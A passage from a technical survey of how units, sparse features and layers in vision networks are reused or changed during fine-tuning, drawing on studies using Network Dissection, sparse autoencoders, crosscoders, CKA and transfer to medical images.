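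Experts can label what individual units detect. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to recognise cancer in breast X-rays. Two radiologists and a medical physicist then looked at the image patches that most activated individual units. Across 134 units, they recognised many signs that radiologists use in diagnosis, such as calcifications and masses with spiky edges, even though the training labels only indicated whether cancer was present. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others mixed several signs.

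Wu and colleagues chose some of the 134 units because their top patches mostly showed cancer, so the units were not a random sample. The experts labelled units only in the fine-tuned networks, so the study can't show which detectors were new. An ImageNet unit that detects small bright dots might have responded to calcifications before the network was trained on X-rays. Showing the experts the top patches from the same X-rays for the original ImageNet network's units would have tested this.

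Another solution is to compare units without reducing each to a word. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues collect the pictures that activate a unit most, crop them to the relevant part, and average the crops' CLIP embeddings. Two units are similar if the cosine similarity of their averages is close to 1. If a unit's label changed from "dog" to "puppy", an exact-match comparison would count the unit as changed, but its average embedding would hardly move. Unlike CLIP-Dissect's score, this comparison wouldn't depend on the other units in the layer. It would still depend on which pictures activate the unit most, and on CLIP, which may not distinguish types of blood cell very well.

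### How well the labels describe the units

Most human tests of labels use only the pictures that activate a unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this amounts to measuring recall, the fraction of a unit's strong activations that the label covers. For example, if three of six animal pictures show pets and a unit fires only on those three, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1 because each covers all three. IoU does distinguish the labels, at 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

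Eighteen measures were put through two checks. The first randomly deletes half of a concept's labels to simulate a concept that is too narrow. The second adds enough false labels to double the total, which simulates a concept that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

| Measure | Units whose score fell after deleting labels | Units whose score fell after adding labels |
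|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| The simpler form of CLIP-Dissect's score | 96% | 59% |

CLIP-Dissect's type of score passed with some settings and failed with others, so Oikarinen and colleagues call its result inconclusive. Network Dissection's measure passed, but they regard passing as a minimum requirement rather than proof of reliability. The human ratings of both methods, including the 71% and 65.5% above, are a type of measure that failed. They can expose a label that is plainly wrong, but not one that is too broad. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning, because a unit labelled "animal" could switch from detecting dogs to detecting horses and keep the same label.

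Labels can also be too narrow. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), raters checked labels from five methods against 90 pictures for each of 200 units, and CLIP-Dissect came second. The study found that methods considering only strong activations tend to give overly specific labels that don't fit the weaker ones. Oikarinen and Weng had similarly noticed that their labels fitted pictures from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations quite well, but were often only loosely related to pictures from the top 1% and 5%. Correlating a unit's activations before and after fine-tuning, over all pictures, would take the weaker responses into account without having to describe the unit in words.

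### Channels visualised during fine-tuning

Labels from before and after fine-tuning don't show how a unit changed in between. Szabó and colleagues generated images for all 7,280 channels of their version of the convolutional network InceptionV1, before and after fine-tuning. They also followed one copy of the network step by step as it learned to recognise facial attributes in CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

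Below a block called Mixed_3c, Szabó and colleagues saw mainly shifts in colour. Above it, the patterns changed too, subtly at first, as in the animal-face detectors that came to respond to human faces, and then more strongly. In the higher layers, the images from the ImageNet network rarely looked like the facial features seen after fine-tuning, so they concluded that fine-tuning had created these features. Several features typical of CelebA appeared after only 100 to 600 photographs, or 10 to 60 weight updates at 10 photographs per update.

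The generated images contain repeating patterns whose period ranges from 4 to about 120 pixels, depending on the channel. This period usually stayed the same during fine-tuning, even when the content of the images changed. A channel may therefore keep detecting things of a certain size while the kind of thing it detects changes, which no concept label would reveal.

The speed of the change is harder to interpret, because a generated image shows only what activates a channel most. Suppose a channel's highest possible response is 10.0 to an animal's muzzle and 9.9 to a human mouth. If fine-tuning raised its response to the mouth to 10.1, the generated image would switch from muzzle to mouth, even though the channel's responses had barely changed.

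Geirhos and colleagues measured how differently InceptionV1 processes generated images and photographs. For its output units, such as the unit for a particular animal, they compared the activations in earlier layers for generated images and photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the generated images were about as different from these photographs as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

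They also prove that knowing which pictures produce a unit's highest and lowest responses isn't enough, in general, to predict its response to a new picture, or even whether that response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Two units can have the same extremes and respond differently to everything in between. So even if a channel's generated image stays the same after fine-tuning, its responses to photographs may have changed. The proof concerns what is possible for neural networks in general, and units in trained networks may be more predictable. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted responses from generated images far better than chance.

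As a partial check on the face network, Szabó and colleagues also produced images with a generator that can only draw realistic faces. The two kinds of image often shared distinctive facial features, which makes it less likely that those features came from the method. But some details that appeared in run after run, such as the apparent gender of the face, turned out to be artefacts. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using generated images together with real pictures, to form hypotheses that are then tested by other means. For the face detectors, that would mean checking whether the channels that once responded most to photographs of animal faces now respond most to photographs of human ones.

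## Comparing sparse features instead of single units

Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and generated images all describe one unit at a time. But a network can represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many units. Fine-tuning might then change the labels of several units even though the network still represents the concept, with a slightly different pattern. How much this matters depends on whether concepts correspond to single units.

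### Rotating a layer's units

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. At each position in an image, the layer's 256 activations define a point in a space with one axis per unit. They randomly rotated this space, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, and ran Network Dissection on the mixtures. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. If all directions were equally meaningful, the two numbers would be about the same. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

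A rotation doesn't destroy any information, because the next layer can undo it. They confirmed this by retraining the layers above from random weights, which gave 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on rotated ones. AlexNet could classify scenes about as well without units that detect nameable things, yet training produced such units. This is probably because the network sets negative activations to zero one unit at a time, which makes the units' axes different from other directions.

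This supports comparing single units in AlexNet, but other networks may differ. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, left AlexNet with far fewer distinct detectors at about the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily. If so, fine-tuning could move a concept from one set of units to another without losing it. Other factors must matter too, because ResNets also use batch normalization and had the most distinct detectors of the five designs the team compared.

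Random mixtures are also weak competition. The experiment shows that units are better than random directions, but carefully chosen directions might be better still.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units respond to things that have little in common. In GoogLeNet, an early version of the Inception design, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026, *Putting a Face to Forgetting*). The features' directions then have to overlap, which causes little confusion as long as few of them are active at once.

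A hypothetical layer has two units and three features. Wheels produce activations in the direction (1, 0), grass in the direction (0, 1), and dogs in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to wheels and dogs, and the second to grass and dogs, so neither unit detects only dogs, even though dogs have their own direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find such directions. It takes a layer's activations x, computes a longer list of feature activations z, and uses z to reconstruct x:

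z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_k|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so training favours explanations that use few of them.

Suppose the invented layer outputs (3, 4). An SAE with all three directions could reconstruct this exactly as 3 units of wheel plus 4 of grass, or as 5 units of dog. The penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so it would learn to use the dog feature alone. This would be a mistake if the picture showed a wheel on grass in those proportions, but SAEs rely on such coincidences being rare.

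In vision transformers, SAEs find some concepts that no single activation dimension matches. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features in DINOv2 that correspond to a heading in ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. A feature for whales, for example, should be active on every kind of whale and on no other class. With a cut-off of 99% of the classes under a heading, 479 of 491,520 sparse features qualified, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original dimensions. However, those dimensions are the values in the class token between layers, not MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show that sparse features are better than units.

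Sparse features need the same scrutiny as unit labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on CLIP with SAEs with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The trained features were not always sharply different from the random ones.

### CLIP before and after adaptation

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used an SAE called PatchSAE to study how CLIP adapts to new datasets. PatchSAE computes features separately for each image patch. Its input is the 768 numbers that layer 11 of CLIP's image encoder outputs for each patch, and it has 49,152 features, 64 times as many. They trained it on ImageNet, and about 149 features are active on a typical patch.

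The features contain most of the information CLIP needs to classify images. When Lim and colleagues replaced layer 11's output with the SAE's reconstruction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. Switching off the features most common in each class reduced accuracy much further, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference.

CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose text encoder output is most similar to the image encoder's output for the picture. The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds a few trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to the inputs and early layers of both encoders. It trains these tokens on a small number of labelled pictures and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged.

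On each of eleven datasets, Lim and colleagues trained MaPLe on half the classes and tested the two halves separately. For every class, they ranked the features by how many patches activated them, before and after adaptation. They counted a feature as newly active if it rose from outside roughly the top 100 to inside the top 50, and as lost if it did the reverse.

| Dataset and classes | Top features kept | Lost | Newly active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
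|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102, trained | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Flowers102, not trained | 11.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 69.3% | 68.4% |
| DTD (textures), trained | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images), trained | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| EuroSAT, not trained | 8.70 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 62.4% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rose by 32 percentage points on Flowers102, while the top features hardly changed. It rose by a similar 30 points on EuroSAT, but there an average of about four features per class became newly active. All datasets except EuroSAT and DTD averaged at most 0.24 newly active features per trained class.

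Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to different classes. For example, suppose a flower activates a yellow-petal feature at 5 and a narrow-leaf feature at 3. If both features have a weight of 0.1 for the correct class, that class scores 0.8. A wrong class with weights of 0.2 for petals and 0 for leaves scores 1.0, so the classifier chooses it. Raising the correct class's leaf weight to 0.2 increases its score to 1.1, and the classifier now chooses correctly even though the activations of both features are unchanged.

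On Flowers102, accuracy fell slightly for the classes left out of training, as we might expect if MaPLe had learned connections for particular classes instead of better features. EuroSAT's untrained classes gained 2.3 active features per class, but their accuracy fell by almost 7 points, so newly active features don't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Why the experiment favoured reuse

MaPLe doesn't change CLIP's weights, so it can't rewrite any of CLIP's detectors and can influence the image encoder only through the added tokens. It also adapts the text encoder, which can change how strongly an image feature counts towards each class without changing the feature itself. Finding mostly old features after MaPLe is therefore much less surprising than finding them after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

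The dictionary also favoured reuse, because Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on the original CLIP and then used it for both versions. Suppose the original network represented only wheels and grass, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adaptation added a dog feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The old dictionary would reconstruct a dog's activations of (3, 4) perfectly as 3 units of wheel and 4 of grass, so the new feature would look like two old ones. Even the newly active features in EuroSAT come from the original CLIP's dictionary, so they can show that old features became active on new pictures, but not that adaptation created new features.

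As a partial check, they trained another SAE on a version of CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet. Switching features off had similar effects with either SAE. But ImageNet was an easy case, since adaptation raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 73.8% and almost no top features changed. Repeating the check on EuroSAT would be more informative. Similar effects on accuracy also don't show that the two SAEs learned the same features.

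The counts miss some changes. They record only whether a patch activates a feature above a low threshold, so a feature whose activation rose from 0.3 to 3 on the same patches would appear unchanged. A feature that rose from rank 120 to rank 60 wouldn't count as newly active either.

The case for remapping is good for Flowers102, where the accuracy gain was large and the adapted network classified pictures correctly using the same top features the original used when it failed. The case is weaker for EuroSAT, where Lim and colleagues found newly active, class-specific features. They leave open whether adaptation can improve what the network detects, and they leave full fine-tuning to future work.

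### Fixed and independent dictionaries

A dictionary from the source network may not fit the target network if training changes all the weights. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, when they followed a small vision transformer through 300 rounds of training on ImageNet. They compared features between stages of training in two ways, using SAEs with 960 features each.

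With a fixed dictionary, the researcher takes the dictionary from one stage, applies it unchanged to the network at another stage, and checks whether each feature still ranks the pictures in the same order. With independent dictionaries, the researcher trains a new SAE at each stage and, for each feature in the first dictionary, looks for the feature in the second whose ranking of the pictures agrees best.

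A fixed dictionary can miss a feature that remains after fine-tuning but changes direction. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, found this kind of change when they fine-tuned DINOv3 to recognise individual gorillas. They used linear classifiers instead of SAEs to find the direction that best separated males from females in each layer. The sexes were about as easy to separate after fine-tuning as before, but the direction changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last.

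At a cosine of 0.25, a feature with a strength of 8 would contribute only 2 along its old direction. Ranking the pictures corrects for the lower strength, but other features that now overlap with the old direction can mask what remains. Two different directions can sometimes separate the same groups, so a low cosine doesn't prove that this has happened. Nolting and colleagues therefore applied the classifiers from each network to the other. The classifiers worked well in most layers but worse near the output, so a fixed dictionary is probably least reliable there.

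SAEs trained separately on the source and target networks can be used to match a feature even if its direction has changed, but only if both SAEs learn the feature. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same network and data can produce different concepts. A missing match may therefore result from SAE training rather than fine-tuning. Training two SAEs on the source network would give a baseline. If 75% of the first SAE's features had a close match in the second, and 70% had one in the target network's SAE, fine-tuning would explain little of the 30% without a match.

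Järve and colleagues use the higher of the two scores. This makes them less likely to miss a surviving feature but more likely to accept a false match, because each feature has two chances to match and one of the scores is the best of hundreds of correlations. Researchers also can't find new features with the higher score if every comparison starts from the source dictionary. They have to start with the target's features and look for any that have no match in the source.

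Features can also move between layers. Most movement in this network was towards earlier layers and happened early in training, with an average shift of about 2.5 layers at the most affected points. A comparison restricted to one layer would count some of these features as lost. But this network was learning its first task from random weights, and Järve and colleagues suggest studying fine-tuning in future work.

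### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one set of features for both networks. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, give a standard version. With S for the source network and T for the target, it computes

z = BatchTopK(½(W_enc,S x_S + W_enc,T x_T))

x̂_S = W_dec,S z

x̂_T = W_dec,T z

BatchTopK keeps the largest feature activations in a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no separate sparsity penalty. Each feature has one activation but two directions, d_S in the source and d_T in the target. A feature can therefore change direction during fine-tuning and still count as the same feature.

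To decide whether a feature belongs mainly to one network, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖d_S‖ / (‖d_S‖ + ‖d_T‖)

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature is mostly specific to the source. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 0 suggests one that fine-tuning created. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this kind of measure to follow features through the training of language models, because SAEs trained on single checkpoints can't separate shared features from unique ones.

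The evidence that such labels can be wrong also comes from language models. Kassem and colleagues cite work by Minder and others on two errors that the usual sparsity penalty can cause. In shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's activity or the length of its direction too much. If a feature contributes only a little to the source network, training may remove that contribution, and R will wrongly make the feature look new. In decoupling, a concept common to both networks ends up as separate features that each look specific to one of them. BatchTopK is meant to reduce these problems, but it has not been shown to remove them in image classifiers.

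Crosscoders can also miss real changes. If fine-tuning affects only a few rare inputs, representing the change hardly improves the reconstruction, so common features shared by both networks fill the limited number that can be active at once. Kassem and colleagues add a loss term for the difference between the two networks' activations and reserve some features for it. Across ten fine-tuned language models, this recovered features that changed the models' behaviour when strengthened or weakened.

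A value of R near 0.5 doesn't guarantee a shared meaning either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two language models with different designs and found 18,940 apparently shared features. Some had nearly opposite directions in the two models, which suggests that the crosscoder overestimated what they had in common. This problem should be smaller for a network and its fine-tuned copy because their activations are more alike, but the cosine between d_S and d_T is easy to report alongside R.

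Another problem comes from adding the two encoders' outputs together. Suppose only the target network detects clock faces, and the source network detects walls. Clocks usually hang on walls, so a clock feature computed entirely from the target's activations would also help reconstruct the source's. It would then get a direction in both networks and look shared. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, found that using separate encoders in a crosscoder doesn't generally produce matching features on its own. They instead train a complete SAE for each network and penalize differences between the two SAEs' feature activations on the same input. The clock feature would then be penalized unless the source network could compute it too.

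We can also model only what fine-tuning changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model trained to reason at length. The method keeps the original MLPs and trains sparse features to add the difference fine-tuning made to their outputs. Only about 9% of these features seemed directly related to reasoning, while 48% looked like ordinary language features. The features show which inputs the model now processes differently, but not whether the original model already represented the same concept.

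### Predicting one network's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, a method that compares vision models without a shared dictionary. For each class, it cuts images into patches and approximates a network's activations on them as combinations of ten concepts. It then predicts the strength of each concept from the other network's activations, using a weighted sum with few nonzero weights. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

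One test of RSVC used two networks trained to recognise birds. A small pink square appeared on 70% of the first network's training photographs of one species, the common eider. It appeared on half of the second network's training photographs of every species, so it couldn't help that network tell them apart. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that couldn't be predicted from the second network's activations, and its similarity score was near zero. Two other concepts were highly similar between the networks.

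The differences are harder to name on ordinary pictures. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a vision transformer's activations to predict a ResNet's concept for hands lifting a barbell. The predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near gym equipment. The transformer apparently represented the equipment but not the lifting.

RSVC also tests whether such differences affect the first network's output. It replaces one concept's strengths in that network with those predicted from the second, and passes the result to the first network's classifier. Poor predictions changed the class scores when the concept was important, but not when it was unimportant. This comes closer to testing a unit's full role than matching activations alone.

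For a fine-tuned network, predicting in both directions would be useful. If the target's activations predicted all the source's concepts, but the source's activations couldn't predict one of the target's, fine-tuning would seem to have added a concept without removing any. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because a weighted sum can extract information that the source network never used. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not compare a network with its fine-tuned copy in any of their four main pairs. The closest pair was two transformers with different pre-training, both fine-tuned on birds.

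### Vision networks with retrained weights

The study by Masip and colleagues is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. To explain why networks forget earlier tasks, they trained a vision transformer on a sequence of tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used crosscoders to track its features. All the pictures came from one collection, so the domain changed less than it does between product photographs and satellite images.

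Damage to a feature is different from a failure to read it. A feature is damaged if it fades or its direction moves too close to those of other features, because later layers then can't recover it cleanly. If its direction changes but stays distinct, later layers may still misread it, but further training can correct the misreading. With a fixed dictionary, both cases could look like a lost feature. A crosscoder can help tell them apart through the lengths and directions of d_S and d_T, but finding out whether the target network still uses the feature requires ablation.

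For a fully fine-tuned classifier, a researcher could train one crosscoder on the source and target networks and another on the source network and a from-scratch control, using pictures from both datasets each time. Features that the source shares with the target but not with the control would be the best candidates for inheritance. Repeating the training with different random starting weights for the crosscoders would show which candidates are stable.

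## How depth and the distance between datasets affect reuse

Accounts of transfer learning often describe early layers as general and late layers as specific. Early units detect edges and colours, which occur in any photograph, and late units detect things that matter mainly for the original classes. If this is right, units near the input should be more likely to keep their roles than units near the output, and late units should keep theirs only when the original and new datasets are similar. The best-known evidence is a 2014 experiment that tested whole layers rather than individual units.

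### Freezing the lower layers

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves of 500 classes, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, added new upper layers with random weights, and trained these on the other half. If the resulting network is as accurate as one trained entirely on that other half, the copied layers are general, at least for these two datasets.

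A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because freezing part of a network might lower accuracy even when the data stays the same. As a control, they copied and froze the first n layers of a network trained on the same half, then retrained the rest. A normally trained network classified 62.5% of validation images correctly, and the table compares the frozen networks with that figure.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from a network trained on the same half | Copied from a network trained on the other half |
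|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss, mostly also present in the control |
| 6 | almost no loss | clear loss, mostly absent from the control |
| 7 | almost no loss | about 8 percentage points |

The control lost accuracy because training didn't recover the original upper layers, which would have restored full accuracy. The frozen layers therefore still held the necessary information. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training. Suppose a unit in layer 4 responds to both wheels and plates, and a unit in layer 5 corrects for this by subtracting the output of a plate detector. Two layers training together can develop this arrangement gradually, but if layer 4 is frozen, a new layer 5 has to learn the correction alone.

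The control lets us separate the loss caused by broken co-adaptation from the loss caused by specialisation. If a normal network scored 62%, the control 58% and the transfer network 56%, we could attribute four points to broken co-adaptation and two to features that suit the wrong classes. (These numbers are invented, and the subtraction assumes the two losses add up.) In the real experiment, co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

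Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss. The controls returned to normal accuracy, and networks with layers from the other half exceeded it by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 2.1 points when they had inherited at least five layers. These networks also beat fine-tuned controls that had trained for just as long, by 1.4 and 1.7 points respectively, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The upper layers were therefore too specialised to use unchanged but a good starting point for further training.

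The experiment provides limited evidence about single units. Frozen units can't change, so the results show how useful the old detectors are for the new classes, not whether fine-tuning would have changed them. A layer's accuracy is also weak evidence of how many of its units are useful.

### Man-made objects and natural ones

The random halves were very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half contained six or seven of them on average, so a cat face detector would help with both.

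To make the halves less alike, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They assigned 68 borderline classes by hand, putting pizza in the man-made half and strawberries in the natural half. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 25 points instead of 8. The gap between the two kinds of split grew with depth, as we would expect if late units are more specialised.

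Even these distant features worked better than random weights. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two frozen layers of random weights and was close to chance with three or more. However, the network with three random layers failed to train properly, and Yosinski and colleagues note that other settings might have worked better.

Both halves still come from the same photograph collection, so they differ much more in their classes than in picture style. Studies of medical images test a larger difference.

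### From photographs to chest X-rays

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on the CheXpert dataset and measured the similarity between networks with CKA, a layer-wide score from 0 to 1. A ResNet-50 starts with a convolutional layer, followed by four large blocks.

| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
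| Source and fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two networks from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The similarity between the source and the fine-tuned network falls steadily with depth. In the last block, it is lower than the similarity between the fine-tuned network and one not trained on ImageNet (0.05 against 0.08), so CKA provides no evidence of inheritance there. In block 1, two fine-tuned networks resemble each other much more than the fine-tuned network in the table resembles its source. Much of the change must therefore have been the same in both runs, which suggests that the X-rays, rather than random drift, caused it.

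The scores for networks trained from scratch are surprisingly low. Li and colleagues found a counterpart for 83% of first-layer units in separately trained AlexNets, but here two networks trained on the same X-rays score 0.002 in the first layer. The two studies used different networks and images, but the scoring method may also make unrelated networks look less alike than they are. The order of the scores is probably more reliable than their size.

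The scores don't always decline steadily either. For a network fine-tuned on clip art, the scores against the source fell from 0.33 to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15, then rose to 0.50 in the last block, possibly because the clip art shows everyday objects such as birds and planes, so ImageNet's late object detectors were still useful. But two networks fine-tuned on clip art had a similarity of only 0.12 in that block, which is hard to reconcile with both having kept the same detectors.

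### Putting the old weights back

CKA measures how much a layer's activations changed, but not whether the change affected accuracy. A simple way to test this is to reset one layer or block (a "module") of the fine-tuned network to its ImageNet weights and leave the rest unchanged. The module is critical if accuracy collapses, but if accuracy hardly drops, the old detectors would still work.

Module criticality refines this test by trying intermediate positions and adding noise. Let θ₀ be the module's weights before fine-tuning and θ_F its weights afterwards. The points on the straight line between them are

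θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_F

where α = 0 means the old weights and α = 1 the new ones. At each point, the method adds random noise with standard deviation σ and measures the network's average error. The criticality is

μ = min over α and σ of α²‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²

among the combinations that keep the average error below a chosen limit ε. A module scores low if it still works close to its old weights and tolerates a lot of noise there. Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during fine-tuning. If the best combination for one is α = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, its criticality is 0.01 × 100 / 0.25 = 4. If the other needs α = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, its criticality is 0.64 × 100 / 0.04 = 1,600.

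Neyshabur and colleagues also followed the curved path of training, scaled the noise to the size of the weights, and started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one. On CheXpert, modules closer to the output were generally more critical, and they conclude that reuse happens mainly in the lower layers. But the first convolutional layer was critical in the simple test, even though its activations had changed least as measured by CKA. A small change in the first layer can have a large effect because every later layer depends on it.

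As with freezing, the test applies to a whole module, so a module can pass either because all its units kept their roles or because the units that changed weren't important.

### Dataset size, distance and architecture

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* that CheXpert is an unusual case because it is both large and unlike ImageNet. They fine-tuned four kinds of network on five medical datasets, using three kinds of starting weights: the ImageNet weights, ordinary random weights, and random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the ImageNet weights. The third kind keeps the scale of the ImageNet weights but removes every learned detector.

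The table shows how much better the ImageNet weights did than random weights of the same scale. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that an existing network computes on two sets of pictures.

| Dataset | Pictures | Distance from ImageNet | Gain, DeiT-S | Gain, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (retinas) | 3,662 | 160 | 0.173 | 0.040 |
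| DDSM (breast X-rays) | 10,239 | 155 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 25,331 | 141 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,316 | 181 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue samples) | 327,680 | 202 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

On the two largest datasets, ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from ImageNet's detectors, whereas the transformer gained on all five datasets. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a network's design. A convolutional network is designed to process small neighbourhoods of an image, but a transformer like DeiT has to learn to do so, and even 200,000 X-rays may be too few. When they trained DeiT without the ImageNet weights, its early layers did not learn to attend locally.

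They conclude that detectors matter more when the new dataset is small or close to ImageNet. The effects of size and distance are hard to separate with these five datasets, because the two largest are also the two most distant. The scores also aren't comparable from row to row, since APTOS, ISIC and the other three use different performance measures. Comparing the two networks within a row is more reliable.

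To find out which layers mattered, researchers gave the first few blocks ImageNet weights and the others random weights of the same scale. In DeiT, performance jumped once the early blocks had ImageNet weights, and a version with only the first 5 of its 12 blocks did about as well as the full network. In convolutional networks on the smaller datasets, each additional block with ImageNet weights helped a little. On the large datasets, the number of blocks with ImageNet weights made hardly any difference.

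CKA gave similar results. After fine-tuning, DeiT's early and middle layers still resembled the source, but its later layers had diverged from it. In ResNet-50, only the last layers had diverged. With more data, the change began at layers closer to the input in both networks. Whether a layer keeps its features therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the network, and the same layer might change much more on 200,000 pictures than on 4,000.

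The DeiT result also affects how to interpret changes in single units. If DeiT's last seven blocks contribute little on a medical dataset, their units could change completely without much effect on accuracy.

### Wheels, windows and cars

Depth matters partly because later units combine the outputs of earlier ones. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting unit in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. In an ordinary convolutional network, the connection between a unit and one in the next layer is a small grid of weights, one for each position. The car unit's weights from window detectors are positive near the top of the grid, and those from wheel detectors are positive near the bottom, so the unit responds to windows above wheels.

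This arrangement suggests why a part detector might outlast a detector for the whole object. Cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. If the new dataset has bicycles but no cars or buses, wheel detectors are still useful, but a unit that detects windows above wheels is not. Fine-tuning could then change what the car unit detects and leave the wheel units almost unchanged.

How well features can be reused depends on which parts the datasets have in common. Wheels are common among man-made objects but absent from animals and plants, which may be one reason features transferred so poorly between ImageNet's man-made and natural halves. Chest X-rays contain no wheels or windows, so wheel and window detectors are no more useful there than a car detector. Only edges, textures and simple shapes are likely to recur.

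Fine-tuning may also disturb features for whole objects more easily. In the layer after mixed4c, InceptionV1 has no separate car unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. Fine-tuning on a dataset that needs better dog detectors could therefore change the car feature even if it left all the wheel detectors intact.

The explanation is plausible, but *Zoom In* didn't test it, because Olah and colleagues did not fine-tune the network. They saw the same simple detectors, such as those for curves, in several architectures and in networks trained on Places, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The account of the car unit is also simplified. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that it includes only the connections for windows, wheels and car bodies and ignores the unit's other inputs. If those inputs matter,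 fine-tuning could change the car detector even if the wheel detectors survive and the new dataset is full of cars.

Part detectors tend to appear in earlier layers than object detectors, so depth could explain the difference in reuse between them. A direct test would compare the two types within the same layer. The animal-face detectors that came to respond to human faces are an ambiguous case, because they still detect the same general kind of part, a face, but their exact role changed.

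### First layers that change a lot

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, challenge the idea that the earliest layers transfer best. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on twelve datasets, including birds, satellite images, paintings and ultrasound scans, and measured how far the weights moved. Their score for a layer is

T = D(θ_r, θ_B) / D(θ_A, θ_B)

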